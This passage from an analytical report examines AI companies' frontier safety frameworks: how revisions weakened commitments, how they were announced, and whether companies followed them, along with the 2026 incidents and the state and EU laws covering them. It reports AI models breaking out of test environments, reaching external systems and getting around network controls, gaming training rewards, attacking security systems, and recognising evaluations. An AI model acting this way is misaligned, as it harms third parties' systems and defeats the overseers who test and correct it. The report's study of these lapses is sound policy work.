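The rows contain one more strengthening than the total of 306 allows, because Zhu's figures for Google DeepMind's version 3.0 are slightly inconsistent.

The 75% figure excludes additions and the commitments that companies kept. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. The older versions contained about 540 commitments, and companies left roughly as many intact as they weakened.

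Additions don't always strengthen a framework, though, since a company can remove a firm promise and add three soft ones. Meta's revision is the hardest to judge. It added 57 commitments, more than any other revision, but it also changed the response to a "high" risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The older text already called for reducing the risk of such a model, and the new one requires strong additional evidence that the safeguards withstand attack, so even this change partly strengthens the framework.

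OpenAI's revision weakened or removed 30 of the 32 existing commitments that it changed. In the first version, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing, but the second has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. xAI's December 2025 framework required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The June 2026 version replaced that limit with a general standard of acceptable risk.

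Google DeepMind has both weakened and strengthened its framework. In September 2025 it weakened most of the commitments it changed, but in its latest revision, seven months later, it strengthened 10 of 16.

### What did the companies announce?

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the company had announced it. If the account named the commitment or its general class but not the direction or substance, the company had partly announced it. Otherwise the change was silent. The silent revision rate has two forms:

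Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes, of which it announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention 10. The share not fully announced (the strict rate) is 24 ÷ 42, or 57%, and the share not mentioned at all (the lenient rate) is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%. Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, the rates are 64% and 30%. About a third of all the changes were partly announced, meaning that the company named the right area but did not say what had changed there. For instance, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, but did not say that it had deleted the only number from one of them, a doubling of the speed of AI progress.

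Some changes went unannounced because the company replaced a file under the same label. In March 2025, Meta reposted its framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations. The first is "structural secrecy", an idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Specialisation keeps anyone in an organisation from seeing everything that has changed. That would make changelogs incomplete, but not more likely to omit weakenings than strengthenings. The second explanation, decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, does predict this bias, so Zhu prefers it.

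However, the evidence for decoupling is modest. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, since companies did not mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. They usually mentioned the area in which they had loosened a promise, but they were less likely to say plainly that they had loosened it.

### How reliable is the coding?

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round, and other runs and versions of Claude then checked the results. Anthropic is one of the companies in the study, but its revisions were rated among the most weakened, so favouritism towards it is unlikely to explain the findings. Without Anthropic, the share of weakenings falls from 75% to 67%.

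More seriously, every coder used the codebook Zhu wrote, and Zhu settled the disagreements. The coders may have agreed only because they had the same instructions, which could be wrong.

The finding about the direction of changes is still firmer than the finding about whether companies announced them. On a sample of fifty commitments, two further Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about what had happened to each one, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On whether the company had announced the change, they scored about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. The lenient rate was also unstable, falling from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

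The method also gives every change the same weight. Microsoft's longer review interval and the removal of a promise to stop training a dangerous model each count as one weakening.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model in training proved as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed this promise.

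Anthropic had already softened the promise in October 2024. Its original 2023 policy committed the company to pause whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe. The revision let the company use interim safeguards instead, provided they gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account, which stressed that the basic commitment remained.

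In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic explained the main change at length, giving three reasons. First, tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory study didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company could not meet the highest standards alone. RAND, an American research organisation, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

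Anthropic also argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism.

Version 3.0 adds other duties in return. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are public but not "hard commitments". If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' models are already dangerous, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight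 body, must both approve the report.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model "if someone else did it first". The policy's text largely supports his objection. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if every rival with a comparable model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither condition covers a close race in which one rival is careless, the situation that most worries the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the appendix on competitors.

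The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to stop, which had no exception for careless rivals. But signatories may change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic did explain.

Mowshowitz also asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and it credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. If its example had that much influence in 2023, other companies could follow its retreat too.

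### When rivals' conduct affects the rules

Frameworks took rivals' conduct into account before Version 3.0. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on that version, says the company had always warned in its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added its exception for cases where rivals are less careful. According to Zhu, Google DeepMind followed in September with a provision that lets it consider, when deciding whether to deploy a model, how much risk the model adds to that from competitors' models.

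The argument for such clauses is sensible. If attackers can already get dangerous help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model may be burdensome and protect few people. But the argument becomes a problem when several companies apply it to one another, which is why Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could allow standards to weaken collectively.

For example, suppose Birch releases a model whose safeguards fail against one attacker in ten. Alder's safeguards fail against one in a hundred. Alder decides that attackers will use Birch's model anyway, so letting its own safeguards fail against one in twenty would add little risk. Cedar does the same. Each decision looks harmless by itself, but attackers now have three weakly protected models to try. If Birch later repairs its safeguards, Alder and Cedar can each cite the other to justify keeping the lower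 standard, so it would remain in place.

OpenAI's clause requires it to stay more protective than the other developer. Two companies can't each be more protective than the other, so Alder and Cedar could not remain in this position if both had to keep meeting that condition. A clause that only lets a company consider its rivals would not prevent this.

Such clauses can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that clearly reduces risk more than its own and costs no more to implement, but it does not promise to delay a model while it catches up.

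### Are the companies heading for the same lower point?

Convergence on a lower standard would mean that the same companies' scores had both fallen and moved closer together. Zhu measures the direction of change within each company, not the distance between companies, so the 75% can't show whether the frameworks converged.

Revisions by six companies look more like several of them weakening their frameworks together than like a narrowing gap. Stelling and colleagues had scored all six frameworks for detail before the revisions, which allows a rough check. If the companies were converging, Anthropic, which had the highest score, should have weakened its framework while the lowest scorers strengthened theirs. Anthropic did weaken 93% of the existing commitments it changed, but the three lowest scorers of the six, Microsoft, xAI and Naver, also weakened between 66% and 73% of those they changed.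 These counts don't measure how large the changes were.

The wording also gives mixed evidence. Zhu notes that companies repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds and triggers. Google DeepMind deleted its reference to a doubling of AI progress, and Anthropic dropped a rule requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Such deletions would make the frameworks similarly vague. But Anthropic's version 3.0 defines its threshold for automated research as compressing two years of past AI progress into one, which is almost the number Google DeepMind had removed five months earlier.

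The strongest sign of convergence is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all have provisions about competitors. They may have copied one another, but they could also have followed METR, which suggested an exception of this kind in 2023, or responded separately to the competition they all face. Five of the twelve companies have not revised their frameworks, so any convergence is far from industry-wide.

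### Is revision a form of learning?

Karnofsky, who also helped METR develop the original idea for such policies, argues that critics are wrong to treat every loosening as a betrayal. Writing for himself, not the company, he says he always saw the first policy as a draft to improve and never considered a voluntary pause a core goal. He says the aims were to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks.

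Karnofsky's strongest argument is that a rigid promise can lead to bad safety work. Under the old policy, Anthropic was expected to protect its future models against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no plausible way to do this without something like a pause of several years, and he thought the requirement put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. That is easy to believe, because staff have a strong reason to conclude that a model hasn't reached a threshold that would stop the business.

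Smaller changes also fit his account. Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six after it found that the shorter interval led teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. Karnofsky also credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which is evidence that the policy changed the company's conduct and was not just ceremonial.

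Learning explains why a company would drop a test that doesn't work, but not why OpenAI dropped a promise of government access. Learning that tests are ambiguous also doesn't determine whether a company should strengthen or weaken its framework. Anthropic responded to ambiguous biological results by keeping its stronger safeguards, but responded to the wider problem of ambiguity by giving up its promise to pause.

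Karnofsky also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company is responsible for that impression. Anthropic therefore gained some trust in 2023 from a promise that at least one of its designers considered provisional. Anthropic would have been more honest if it had labeled its firm and experimental commitments separately from the start, as version 3.0 does.

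A revision that follows an incident is a better test of learning, because outsiders can compare the new rules with what went wrong. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after its own model Astra neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing costs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research and internal use as well as for public release. A framework that firmly commits OpenAI to measures this expensive would be much better evidence of learning than another list of flexible goals.

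## Do companies do what their frameworks say?

Most of what a framework requires happens inside the company, but outsiders can see some of the results. Developers often publish a system card with a new model, reporting how they tested it and which thresholds they think it has reached. In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement, according to excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Outsiders can also see when a company adds safeguards, delays a model or lets others test it. Anthropic, for example, has let American and British government testers examine its safeguards, and says the testers' work has made its systems more secure.

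A delayed release is stronger evidence than a system card. A system card costs little to produce, and the company chooses what goes into it. Delaying a model that is ready to sell costs money, so a company is unlikely to do it only for appearances. But companies also delay products for ordinary reasons, such as bugs, so unless the framework called for the delay, it isn't evidence that the framework works.

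Companies' own progress reports are weaker evidence. Three days before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its Bletchley and Seoul commitments, citing the framework it had issued in December 2023. That framework is older than the Seoul commitments, so it isn't evidence that those commitments changed anything.

### Grading companies from outside

The broadest recent attempt to judge companies' conduct is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June, and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, against fixed standards rather than against one another. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall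 score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale that goes up to 4.3.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- |
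| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The last two columns allow a rough comparison between what companies wrote and what they did. The grade for safety frameworks mainly covers what companies have published, and uses indicators from SaferAI, whose researchers also scored the twelve frameworks. The grade for risk assessment covers the tests companies carried out, including trials with human volunteers and testing by outsiders. The two grades differ by at most one step for each of the five companies that have a framework.

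If companies wrote frameworks purely for show, there would be little reason to expect better testing from those with better frameworks. The match is therefore evidence against ceremonial adoption. It is weak evidence, because the same experts could grade both areas, and a good impression of a company's framework may have made them more generous about its tests. Both grades also depend on what companies disclose, so an open company will tend to do well on both. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

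xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall, but DeepSeek and Mistral had not published frameworks, so only xAI's grade is relevant to whether companies follow theirs. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It also found no procedure linking crossed thresholds to release decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI had not answered the questionnaire, for the first time since the first edition, so it may have had procedures the experts never saw.

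Seven months earlier, xAI had done much better on one indicator in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, which checked whether companies had carried out the Seoul commitments. The institute said Anthropic and xAI had "substantially implemented" their frameworks, meaning most of the policies, processes and safeguards in them were operating. It rated OpenAI's implementation as still in progress and could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got.

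The ratings for Anthropic and xAI are based on the companies' own survey answers. At least one other entry looks wrong. The indicator lists Z.ai as having a published framework, but METR did not find one, and neither did the institute in its own 2026 index.

Both of the institute's findings about xAI could still be true. A framework that requires little is easy to implement, as with the hypothetical company Birch. A company with a demanding framework might honestly answer that it had implemented only half of it, and would then get a worse rating than Birch. A measure of implementation is useful only alongside a measure of what the company promised.

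### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

In summer 2026, OpenAI declared for the first time that one of its models had reached Critical, the threshold at which its framework calls for a halt to development. The events of that summer are therefore a better test of whether companies follow their frameworks than any survey.

In July, agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the agents were using an unreleased model other than Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

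The table lists what OpenAI did next. The company described the steps up to September in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported the 11-day stop in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and Bloomberg reported the decision about GPT-6.1 in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

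| When | What OpenAI did | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | To make its research systems more secure |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | It could not rule out Critical |
| Until 28 August | Held back a large training run for future versions of Astra | To set stricter safety and security requirements first |
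| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and announced limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities | Further tests, including attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system |
| After 20 September | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training had got around network controls |
| Late September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope |

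It is not clear that OpenAI's framework required what the company did in August, although Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it required the slowdown. Under the framework, once a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for model weights. If those controls were the Critical standard, OpenAI could continue the rest of the work, but it did not describe them that way. If they were something less, the framework required a full halt.

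OpenAI could reply that Astra had not yet reached Critical on 7 August. The framework requires additional safeguards, but not a halt, for models that the company forecasts will reach Critical. That defence no longer applied after 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the designation. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. Whether it complied therefore depends entirely on whether the requirements it introduced in August count as a Critical standard, and only OpenAI decides that.

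OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August, it was still planning that update, and on 1 September it assessed Astra against the 2025 thresholds. The 2025 statement wasn't a promise, but an updated framework would have been the obvious place to define the Critical standard. Outsiders could then have compared OpenAI's safeguards with a rule written in advance.

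The framework had much less to do with the two-week pause. In September, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident as its reason, and the framework doesn't require a pause in training other models after a break-in by one model. The framework only partly explains the limits on access. Before releasing a Critical model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it may choose to restrict access to trusted users as one of them.

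The later steps are harder to classify. The framework also requires sufficient safeguards while OpenAI is developing a Critical model, and a model getting onto the internet during training is good evidence that they are not sufficient. If that model was at Critical, OpenAI probably had to stop. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was also unhappy with how GPT-6.1 Astra reported its work to users. Customers dislike software that exceeds its instructions and describes its work badly, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to withhold the model. In November, OpenAI presented the decision as a matter of meeting its safety standards.

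### Anthropic pauses without a pledge

Anthropic removed its general promise to pause from version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026, but within six months it was pausing some of its work.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing by an outside evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's response. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also stopped using the riskier environments for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks. By 31 August the evaluations had resumed under stricter rules, and so had most of the training.

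Anthropic gave the incidents as its reason for pausing and did not cite its framework. The framework commits it to a delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead over rivals. Anthropic did not claim to be in such a situation, so on the public evidence the pause was voluntary.

It had made similar choices earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, which had started to exploit flaws in how the training process scored its work. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

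All this supports Holden Karnofsky's view that the old pledge was not the main reason Anthropic was careful. The old pledge also probably would not have required the August pauses. It applied when Anthropic lacked the safeguards or security that its framework required for a model as capable as the one it was training. The July incidents happened on another organisation's systems, where someone had left internet access open by mistake.

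But Anthropic chose these pauses without having promised them, so nobody outside the company could have cited a rule to demand them or to object when they ended. They were also much less disruptive than the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared the old rules might require. They show that Anthropic will stop some work for some weeks after an accident, but not that it would stop training its best model for a year because of something that had not happened yet.

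Anthropic does seem to be keeping one of the duties it took on in exchange, since it refers to a risk report from August. In November, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame that draws on Axios, reported that Anthropic had also delayed a stage of pre-training, the first phase of building a model, to strengthen security. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a general halt.

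### How much do the frameworks bind?

The best evidence that a framework changed a company's conduct comes from the Astra case. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, used tools. When it decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The Critical threshold can explain why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than Sol, while the incident can't. OpenAI might have reacted to the same test results without a framework, but it had written the threshold 16 months earlier and publicly applied it to a valuable product.

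The best evidence against the frameworks is that most of the year's pauses followed accidents. A framework is supposed to make a company act on test results, before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses and Anthropic's pauses in August all came after a model had gone somewhere it should not have. Companies have also loosened their conditions for halting before those conditions could apply. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

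OpenAI also had sole authority to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient, and it was under commercial pressure to conclude that they were. It announced that the safeguards were good enough for release 25 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical. That may have been enough time, because the company had been strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards since February.

### Following the rules without reducing the risk

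None of this proves that either company broke its framework. The incidents are better evidence of the second kind of decoupling, in which a company carries out its policy but the policy does not achieve its goal.

Testers usually switch off a model's refusals when testing for dangerous abilities, which is why the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents were running without cybersecurity safeguards. The testers then give a model that is skilled at hacking a difficult hacking task. If the test environment has a security gap, the evaluation can cause the harm it was supposed to measure. A stricter framework might require a company to run more of these tests, which would create more chances for an accident.

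OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Its framework required safeguards against misuse before it released a model with High cybersecurity abilities, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. An evaluation may not have counted as a release or as large-scale internal use. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Both companies have since tightened these practices, so the gap between the safeguards they use and the aims of their frameworks may not be permanent.

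Anthropic also had a simpler gap between rule and practice, in its internal procedures rather than its framework. Automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use. To see how much this could matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could be cheated. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Capability thresholds would not catch this problem, because they measure what a model can do, not what its training has encouraged it to do.

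It is just as hard to tell whether the new safeguards work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who could try ten times, with an independent 8.5% chance of success each time, would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection that should stop some of them. The framework gives no figure for how much risk is low enough, so outsiders can't say whether Astra passed.

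In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, which Mowshowitz already considers highly aware of them. A company could therefore run every test in its framework, get excellent results and still learn little about how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

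### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI publishes its decisions about thresholds, but outsiders usually can't see what its Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the leadership overruled it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to overrule the group. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

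Even basic facts about staffing can be in dispute. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

The institute also does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about their security. Nearly every framework promises this protection, but companies did worst on it in the study of earlier voluntary commitments that Bengio and colleagues cite.

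Unreleased models are even harder to track, because a company may use one internally for months before publishing a system card, if it publishes one at all. According to Exame, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control in internal tests and might never reach the public.

Much of the public evidence about the 2026 incidents comes from companies that chose to investigate and publish what they found. Anthropic began its investigation in July only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. A developer that did not check its old evaluations, or checked them and did not publish the results, would have a cleaner public record than either company.

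## Has law taken over from imitation?

California and the European Union have each made part of this voluntary practice a legal requirement. California's SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Before January 2026, a company that ignored its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

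The European Union's route is less direct. Its AI Act gives the makers of the most capable models four broadly worded duties: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The EU Code of Practice explains in detail how a company can meet them. Companies may decline to sign the Code, but the Act still applies to them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

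| Subject | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | Company frameworks, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers of risk, defined by what a model can do | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Nine of twelve had capability thresholds |
| Who sees the framework | The EU's AI Office, within five business days of each update | The public, on the company's website | All twelve companies had published theirs |
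| Review | At least every twelve months | At least once a year | All twelve had a policy on updates |
| Changes | A changelog stating how and why the framework changed | A published justification within 30 days of a material change | Anthropic kept a public history, while xAI gave no account |

Both sets of rules resemble what companies were already doing, but the Code sometimes requires more. Its Measure 4.1 calls for measurable tiers, whereas Microsoft, in its framework as quoted by METR, prefers "qualitative capability thresholds" because they are flexible. The Code also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI has declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity, its highest threshold, so it would need a tier above Critical to satisfy Measure 4.1. It may have defined one in the documents it sends to the AI Office, which are not public.

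SB 53 is looser, because a company has to describe its thresholds but decides what they are and whether to have several tiers. Birch, the hypothetical company whose framework changed nothing about its releases, could comply by publishing the framework and continuing as before.

The duties to explain revisions are also easy to satisfy. Zhu points out that neither California nor the EU requires companies to list each commitment they have changed, so a general remark about more flexible safeguards could be enough. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the framework.

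### What lawmakers dropped

*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of the rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine texts share four measures: a developer must have a framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess its models' risks and reduce them. CSIS found that the state bills closest to industry practice became law, while the strictest proposals failed.

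The clearest failure was California's SB 1047. It would have imposed duties on developers, auditors and the operators of large computing clusters, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

One veto is weak evidence for a general rule, and the governor could have had reasons of his own. Changes to a single bill are better evidence, because the state and its politicians stay the same. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to add a duty to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. Earlier versions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required outside evaluation, protected whistleblowers and barred developers from deploying high-risk models. The final law, which takes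 effect in January 2027, has none of these provisions and copies SB 53's definition of which companies are covered.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Yes | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it had one | Same as SB 53 | Required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
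| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once California had a version that industry could accept, New York and the sponsors of a Massachusetts bill moved quickly towards it, which is imitation among legislators rather than companies.

Illinois is the exception because SB 315, which the state approved in 2026, requires an outside audit. The auditor must report where the developer has failed to comply, and auditors who neglect their duties can face penalties. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also released a draft federal law with a system of independent verification that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted. The lock-in may therefore have been temporary, or it may have applied only while states were first introducing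 frameworks.

Of the provisions states disagree about, audits would do the most to show whether companies follow their frameworks. They could also have effects beyond Illinois. A developer sells the same models in every state, so an auditor who examines its testing for Illinois would also learn how it tested the models it sells elsewhere. But CSIS worries that penalties could discourage the small, independent groups that now do much of this work.

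### Did companies write the rules that bind them?

The similarity between law and practice has two plausible explanations. Legislators may have made a useful voluntary norm enforceable, or companies may have ensured that the law required only what they already did.

The idea for the framework duty came from METR and the companies. METR's proposal and Anthropic's framework both appeared a month before President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which CSIS instead identifies as the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI. The order did influence one feature of the American bills, most of which use its threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to decide which models to cover.

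Companies also tried to influence the laws directly. Anthropic published the Frontier Model Transparency Framework as a recommendation for legislators while they were debating the main state bills. It covered only the largest developers and would mainly require them to disclose their safety practices. SB 53 does much the same. Outside evaluation was dropped from the RAISE Act after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition".

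Still, companies did not get everything they wanted. Most of the laws and bills set deadlines for reporting incidents, which the Seoul commitments did not. Industry complained that the Code's requirement for outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act. The drafters kept the requirement, though a company can avoid it if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators.

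CSIS prefers a third explanation, coevolution, in which the rules developed together because the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's working group on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report on AI policy that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The same few companies advised the drafters everywhere. This resembles DiMaggio and Powell's normative isomorphism, but among the people who draft laws instead of company staff.

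Shared figures may be another sign of these contacts. Earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act used 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage to define a catastrophe, and xAI's 2025 framework used the same figures. Nothing about AI makes them the natural choice, so xAI may have borrowed them from the bills. But both are round numbers that drafters could have chosen independently. California and New York later lowered the threshold for deaths to 50.

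Coevolution describes how the texts came to look alike, but the provisions that legislators dropped are better evidence of who had more power over the texts. Companies accepted a duty to describe their thresholds and safeguards. In California and New York, they avoided mandatory outside checks and any legal bar on releasing a dangerous model. The Code, however, allows a signatory to go ahead only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

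American law therefore covers less than most companies' own frameworks did, since nearly all of them had some halting condition. CSIS illustrates the difference with Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws. That decision was consistent with the Seoul commitments, but no authority could have compelled it.

Making promises enforceable could also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic removed its general promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and companies overall do not seem to have rushed to remove promises. By Zhu's count, 78% of the changes to existing commitments before 2026 weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards, though companies were no more open about what they had changed. Instead of weakening its voluntary policy, a company afraid of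 penalties might leave it alone and write a separate document for regulators that carries less legal risk.

### One policy for the public, another for regulators

Besides its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which first appeared in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. Zhu found that the compliance framework's clause on updates follows SB 53 almost word for word. Coercive isomorphism predicts this kind of borrowing from an official text. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

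In its compliance framework, Anthropic goes a little further than SB 53 requires by promising a changelog. The changelog describes four versions up to July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check whether the descriptions are accurate. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits to the compliance framework, but did not say in its announcement where they had gone.

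Having two documents makes sense for a company that wants to try ambitious ideas without being fined if they fail, but it can also make the more ambitious document less binding. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its "frontier AI framework", so a company that gives that name to its compliance document can argue that the other policy is only a statement of intent.

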